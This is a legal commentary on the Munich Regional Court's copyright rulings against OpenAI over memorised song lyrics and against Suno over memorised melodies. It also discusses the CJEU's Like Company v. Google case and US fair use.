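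The court also found that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public, because people could retrieve them, whether or not anyone did. Anybody with an internet connection could use the chatbot at any time, even without registering. OpenAI objected that it did not keep a finished text ready and that answers varied. But making lyrics available does not require a stored copy, and the variations were too close to the originals to matter. The court also held that it made no difference that the lyrics were already online. Even if the rightholders had agreed to that, a chatbot would bring the lyrics to a new public that they had not considered.

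None of the exceptions for the outputs applied:

- **Data mining:** OpenAI did not explain how an answer to a user served any analysis, and the exception does not cover making works available to the public.
- **Quotation:** a quotation must support a statement or engage with the work, and the court held that a model cannot pursue such a purpose.
- **Pastiche:** the statute treats pastiche alongside parody and caricature, but the court discussed only pastiche. It requires an artistic engagement with the earlier work, which neither the model nor GEMA's simple questions provided.
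- **Private copying:** only natural persons can rely on this exception, and the defendants are companies.

The court's rejection of the private-copying exception depends on who made the copy. A user who was a private individual might have been able to rely on the exception if they had made the copy.

### OpenAI or the user

OpenAI argued that users start the process and determine the content of an answer through their prompts. On that view, OpenAI only supplies a tool, and the courts should treat it more like a search engine or online platform.

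To decide who was responsible for the reproductions, the court applied a principle from German criminal law that whoever controls an act is responsible for it. The defendants operated the models, and the court held them responsible for the models' design and for the memorisation of the lyrics. GEMA's questions triggered the answers but did not determine their content. The court distinguished this from an internet radio recorder, where the user counts as the maker of the recording.

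EU rules govern the right of making available, but the result was the same. A platform that merely hosts other people's content is liable only under additional conditions, such as playing a central and deliberate role. The court did not think OpenAI needed to meet these conditions, because OpenAI itself gave the public access to the lyrics. OpenAI would have met them anyway, as it had known about memorisation since 2021 and ran the service for profit.

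The court left room for exceptions. It said that a provider could lose control over a reproduction to a user who provokes the output, but it did not define provocation. Its emphasis on who determines the content suggests the following answers for prompts that it did not have to consider:

- **Repeating a plain question until the full lyrics appear:** the user adds persistence but no words, so OpenAI would probably remain responsible. After thousands of attempts, it would have a better argument.
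- **Typing the first verse and asking for the rest:** the user supplies the opening, but the continuation comes from the model. OpenAI would probably be responsible for the continuation.
- **Tricking the chatbot into ignoring a filter:** the user supplies no lyrics but deliberately defeats a safeguard. This is the hardest case, because the text still comes from the model.
- **Dictating the text word by word:** the user determines the content, as in OpenAI's 13-question riddle, and would probably be responsible.

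These distinctions matter less for making available to the public, where it is enough that a lyric can be retrieved. If a plain question returns the lyric, OpenAI offers it to everyone, even if one user obtains it by a trick. A user's provocation is also no defence for the copies in the model.

### *Like Company v. Google* at the Court of Justice

The Munich court saw no need to ask the Court of Justice about the data-mining exception because it thought the case clearly fell outside Article 4. But when it found OpenAI negligent, the court conceded that the law was unsettled, which is hard to reconcile with its view that the case was clear.

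The Court of Justice is already considering the exception in *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25), its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, accuses Google of using its articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini and of reproducing those articles in Gemini's answers. A Budapest court referred four questions in April 2025, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers. Google's law firm, Hengeler Mueller, reports that the Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026.

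The facts of the Hungarian case differ from GEMA's because Gemini can retrieve articles from the web while it composes an answer, whereas ChatGPT produced the lyrics without a web search. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026), by Mezei, Kretschmer and other scholars, calls the Hungarian court's reference "factually murky" and urges the Court of Justice to be cautious.

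Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges independently, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his advice. He recommends that the judges not answer the questions on training. There is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the special right of press publishers covers only "online use", which does not include training.

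Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, accepts that training involves reproductions, but in his view the data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that developers must have lawful access to the works and may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Szpunar also finds no reason to narrow the exception under the three-step test, which limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm rightholders. But he warns that some of his views on matters not needed for the case are provisional.

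His view helps AI developers, but it does not necessarily contradict the Munich judgment. The Munich court also accepted that the exception applies to training in principle. A general permission to train does not by itself cover recognisable lyrics that remain in a model.

Szpunar would protect a publisher's wording in chatbot answers, but not the facts in its articles. An answer can infringe the publisher's reproduction right if it reuses the wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, also matters. If the publisher's wording is systematically recognisable in the answers, they generally infringe its right of making available.

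This is a stricter test than the one in Munich, where short recognisable passages were enough. Fifteen words from "Männer" might not replace the whole lyric, though large parts of "Atemlos" could. But the comparison is limited because GEMA relied on authors' copyright, not the separate right of press publishers.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. The Munich court paid more attention to how simple the prompts were. OpenAI had told the court about many measures to prevent its models from reproducing training text. Under Szpunar's test, a court would have to examine how well those measures worked.

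His opinion does not bind the judges. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026. If the judges follow his advice and leave the training questions unanswered, the Munich appeal court will have no binding guidance on whether the exception covers memorised lyrics.

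## GEMA's second case, against the music generator Suno

GEMA's second lawsuit concerned melodies rather than lyrics. On 31 July 2026 the same Munich chamber ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a US company whose online service generates complete songs from written instructions. In LG München I (2026), case 42 O 763/25, the court again found copies of protected works in a model. It also ruled on training that took place in the United States, applying US law.

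### The six works and the course of the case

GEMA sued over "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of...)". It relied only on rights in the compositions, not in the lyrics or recordings. "Atemlos" was also part of the OpenAI case, which concerned its lyrics. GEMA limited its claim on "Mambo No. 5" to the refrain because the song builds on an older piece by Pérez Prado. The court treated the refrain as an independent work because it borrowed only a generic riff from Prado.

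GEMA sent Suno a warning letter on 17 January 2025. GEMA's press release on the judgment, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, dates the claim to 21 January. In October 2025, GEMA extended the claim to cover copying for training. *GEMA VS. THE AI TITANS (SUNO.AI & OPENAI)* (2026), published on the commentary website KI-Codex, reports that Suno tried to have the presiding judge removed. The motion failed but delayed the hearing from 26 January to 9 March 2026. At the hearing, the judges played the originals and Suno's versions. They refused to appoint a musical expert because they considered themselves able to judge what an average listener would recognise.

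### How Suno turns recordings into new songs

Suno released a test version in July 2023 and had more than ten million users by May 2024. Registered users can generate ten songs a day for free, and subscribers pay $10 or $30 a month for more songs and for commercial use. A user enters lyrics or a description, chooses a style and a title, and receives two recordings within seconds. The case concerns versions 3.5 and 4.

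Suno trained its models on millions of complete recordings. It took the six works from YouTube and linked each recording to details from other websites, such as the title, genre and lyrics. Software then cut the audio into slices of about 10 to 50 milliseconds and turned each slice into an audio token, a set of numbers for features such as loudness, timbre and the presence of a voice. This step discards detail by design. During training, the models learned which sounds go with which words and styles.

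The system contains two types of model. A transformer generates tokens one at a time, like the models behind ChatGPT. A diffusion model has learned to distinguish sound from artificially added noise. It repeatedly estimates the noise in its input and removes part of it until a clean signal remains.

### GEMA's prompts

GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a general style, such as "Latino Pop" or "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They gave no instructions on melody, harmony or rhythm. For each song they repeated the same prompt and submitted one recording to the court.

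| Work | Identical prompts | What the court recognised in the recording |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | Same key and tempo, almost the same refrain melody |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | A verse in which every note has a counterpart |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | The interplay of verse and refrain, a simplified bass riff |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | A verse melody that differs by one added note |
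| "Rasputin" | 8 | The same rhythm, a refrain with partly different notes and chords |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | 4 | Most of the melody and the alternating bass |

Because Suno returns two recordings per prompt, the 338 prompts would have given GEMA up to 676 recordings to choose from, 352 of them for "Atemlos". GEMA said it had picked the most striking example for each song and that other recordings infringed too. Suno disputed the claim, but GEMA did not submit the other recordings.

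Suno objected that GEMA had spent months provoking the result. It argued that full lyrics fix the number of syllables, the stresses and the contour of a melody, and so push the model towards the original. It also said that its models were far too small to store even 1 per cent of the training data.

The court replied that repeating an identical prompt does not steer a model, because the probabilities stay the same each time. Lyrics influence where stresses fall and how long notes last, but they do not determine pitch, harmony or tempo, so the same words can fit a slow ballad or a dance track. The court also considered the size of the models irrelevant, since GEMA had never said that they contained all the training data. It added that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the recordings.

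### Whether lyrics can prove that a model has memorised music

GEMA put much more into its prompts for Suno than into its prompts for ChatGPT, but the Suno prompts still contained none of the protected music. Their value as evidence depends on how much of a tune can be inferred from its lyrics.

The court is right that words do not dictate pitch, and this also weakens the objection that GEMA chose one recording from hundreds. If the conventions of a style gave each of 30 notes a one-in-two chance of matching the original, all 30 would match about once in a billion recordings, so 352 attempts would almost certainly not be enough. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why chance is a poor explanation for the verse of "Big in Japan". The evidence is less clear for "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", where the court relied partly on structure and overall effect, although GEMA needed only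 14 and 8 prompts for those songs.

Suno's own account of its technology also helped GEMA. Suno told the court that training data can contain several versions of a work, which strengthens the link between the work's lyrics and its musical features, so a prompt with rare lyrics tends to produce similar music. That comes close to describing memorisation, with the lyrics triggering the reproduction of the music. The court also cited *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study in which Roh and colleagues gave Suno nonsense lyrics that imitated the sound and rhyme of real ones and still got music very close to the originals.

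GEMA's evidence does not show how often the tunes appear. "Atemlos" may have appeared in every tenth recording or only once in 352. That difference would matter to Lemley and Cooper, who doubt that a model contains a copy of something it returns only after hundreds of attempts. A test with lyrics from songs outside the training data would also have helped. The prompts are good evidence that the models had memorised recognisable melodies, but plain questions to ChatGPT were better evidence that ordinary users could easily retrieve the works.

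The court also clarified the "complete adoption" of training data that it had required in the OpenAI case. It explained that a model has memorised a work if it has taken over at least part of the content, and not only patterns and correlations, and that the term does not refer to the amount taken over.

### The four infringements

LG München I found that Suno had infringed copyright in four ways:

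- It copied the works in the United States to train its models.
- It stored models containing the works on servers in Germany, which it used to give German users faster access.
- It communicated the works to the public by offering the models and the music generator.
- It copied the works again in the generated recordings and communicated them to the public.

GEMA lost on one point, its argument that Suno made the works available to the public. The making-available right requires that users can access a work whenever they choose. The court held that a user who may need 176 prompts cannot do so, and that GEMA had not proved more reliable access. The court therefore relied on a broader, unnamed right of communication to the public in section 15(2) of the Copyright Act. It reasoned that, with 2.2 million visitors in one month, enough people could reach the works even if only one prompt in 176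 succeeded.

GEMA lost on the narrower right because the recordings were missing, but this made little practical difference. The court also held Suno rather than the user responsible for the outputs, because even repeating an open-ended prompt 176 times did not amount to provocation.

### Jurisdiction over training in the United States

Section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act normally requires a collecting society to sue where the infringement took place or where the infringer is based. If several disputes with the same infringer would therefore go to different courts, the second paragraph allows the society to bring them all before one of those courts. The Munich court had jurisdiction over Suno's acts in Germany, and it used this rule to extend its jurisdiction to the training in the United States. It relied on a general principle that German rules on local jurisdiction also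 determine international jurisdiction.

Suno objected that the second paragraph only allocates cases over which German courts already have international jurisdiction. The rule's history partly supports this objection. Courts in Berlin, where the collecting society had its seat, used to hear cases about unlicensed music, which was inconvenient for event organisers elsewhere. In the 1960s the legislature moved these cases to the place of infringement. It added the second paragraph to help societies pursue an organiser who travelled from town to town.

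The court answered that the legislature had deliberately chosen abstract wording, which does not require every infringement to take place in Germany. It saw no conflict with international law, because only the power to enforce a judgment is limited to a state's own territory. It also pointed to the case's links with Germany: GEMA has its seat there, most of the authors are German, and the training is closely connected to the infringements in Germany. Citing a blog post by the legal scholar Lutzi, the court added that the rule benefits only collecting societies, which are subject to special regulation. An individual songwriter could not use it to sue over training abroad.

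This limit narrows the ruling but does not fully answer Suno's argument. The second paragraph applies if different courts have jurisdiction under the first, and a German statute cannot give a US court jurisdiction. If the appeal court accepts this argument, it will overturn the findings on US training but can uphold those on the models and outputs in Germany. The claim over training abroad failed in the earlier English Getty case, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out.

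The applicable law was a separate question from jurisdiction. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, a court applies the copyright law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, even if that country is outside the EU. The judges researched US law themselves, partly in the library of Munich's Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, and refused Suno's request for an expert.

### Fair use under US law

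The court found that Suno had copied the works when it downloaded, converted and backed up the recordings. It did not decide whether the weights are also copies under US law, because GEMA had not raised that claim. Suno relied on fair use, a general defence in section 107 of the US Copyright Act. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether it applies.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Suno said it had copied the songs only to extract information about style and structure. It cited *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two US decisions that treated training generative models as highly transformative, meaning that training gave the works a new purpose. GEMA replied that Suno's models generate copies, not something new.

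The court took its test from the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Under that test, even copying for a new purpose needs a justification, as when a parody borrows from the song it mocks, and a court must weigh that justification against any commercial aim. A commercial use with much the same purpose as the original will usually count against the copier. This test is difficult to meet for a paid service that returns a recognisable "Forever Young" as music to listen to.

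The second factor is the nature of the work. US law protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, but this factor can favour someone who copies mainly to reach unprotected ideas, for example by taking software apart to see how it works. GEMA stressed the songs' creativity, and Suno pointed out that they had already been published. Suno's comparison with pure analysis would be stronger if its models had retained only general patterns.

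The third factor is the amount used. Suno had copied entire recordings, which it considered proportionate because excerpts do not show how a song develops over several minutes. GEMA argued that Suno had gone beyond analysis, because the works reappeared in the outputs.

The fourth factor is the effect on the market. GEMA said the generated songs compete directly with the originals, and that Suno had to prove there was no harm. Suno replied that lost licence fees for training do not count as harm. It also said GEMA had not shown that anyone listened to the generated versions instead of the originals, and that the public benefit outweighed any effect on the market.

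The court rejected the fair-use defence because the models had generated songs substantially similar to the originals. The ruling is therefore narrower than GEMA's statement that US law requires AI providers to obtain licences from GEMA. *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says more precisely that unlicensed training infringes copyright if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts.

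This reliance on outputs also distinguishes the case from *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which did not involve models that reproduced the claimants' works at length. But it leaves the ruling open to Suno's objection that GEMA's own representatives had requested the recordings. A US court might give more weight to what ordinary users generate. The Munich court referred to some evidence of this, in online tutorials that explain how to make cover versions by entering well-known lyrics into Suno. Suno said it now blocks such lyrics, while GEMA said the filters did not exist when it sued.

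The parties also disagreed about how Suno had obtained the songs. Suno bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", a frequently changing code that hides the address of each audio file to prevent downloads. US law prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to a work, but Suno argued that the cipher controls only copying, since anyone can listen on YouTube. The order does not separately ban bypassing the cipher. The issue had clearer consequences under German law.

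### Why the German and EU exceptions failed

The data-mining exception did not cover the copies in Suno's models because, as in the OpenAI case, they served no further analysis. The court added that the exception requires lawful access, and Suno had obtained the files by bypassing the cipher. Permission to listen to a stream did not include permission to download it. The cipher counted as an effective protection even though Suno had bypassed it, because otherwise the law would protect only measures that nobody can bypass.

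This second reason could affect more developers because it does not depend on memorisation. If a developer bypasses such a protection while building a training collection in Germany, the exception would not apply even if the finished model retained none of the songs.

Suno also argued that providers of general-purpose models need no licence if they adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as the EU's AI Act requires. The court disagreed because the summary is meant to help rightholders enforce their rights, not to replace those rights.

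Suno also could not rely on the exception for temporary copies. It said that the German servers held each new recording for only a few minutes, but those copies had economic value of their own because they made the service more attractive by letting users listen while the system was still generating the song. Nor could Suno rely on the liability protection for hosting services, because its models had generated the recordings and users had not uploaded them.

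### The order

The injunction bars Suno from copying the six works in the United States to train music models, and from storing them in models in Germany, as it did in versions 3.5 and 4. It also bars Suno from communicating them to the German public through its service and from producing recognisable versions like those in evidence. Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. After the hearing, Suno said that it no longer kept any model weights in Germany, but the court disregarded the statement because it came too late. Like OpenAI, Suno had not given an undertaking backed by a penalty.

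Suno must disclose the number and extent of its infringing acts and the revenue from them. The duty begins on 1 July 2023 for acts in Germany and has no starting date for training in the United States. The court also declared Suno liable for damages but did not set an amount.

Disclosure and damages cover only "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and the "Mambo No. 5" refrain. "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" each have three co-writers, and only two of them, Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd, had signed GEMA's special agreements. Under German law each co-author can act alone to stop an infringement and can authorise GEMA to do so. But the right to exploit a joint work belongs to all the authors together, so two of them could not grant GEMA exclusive rights. GEMA therefore sought only an injunction for those two songs.

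Suno must pay all the costs of the lawsuit and €5,049.70 towards GEMA's lawyers' fees for the warning letter. To enforce the ruling early, GEMA must deposit €150,000 for each of the four parts of the injunction and €70,000 for disclosure and damages.

### Reactions and a possible appeal

GEMA described the judgment as the first by a European court on AI training in the United States. Its chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, said providers who operate in Europe must answer to European courts. Its general counsel, Kai Welp, said GEMA also needed help from European lawmakers to stop providers from moving to countries that do not respect copyright.

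Suno disagreed with the judgment and was considering an appeal, according to Chorally's *German Suno ruling puts AI music licensing under the spotlight*. The law firm Reed Smith stressed in *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) that the judgment was not final. It is unclear whether Suno has since appealed.
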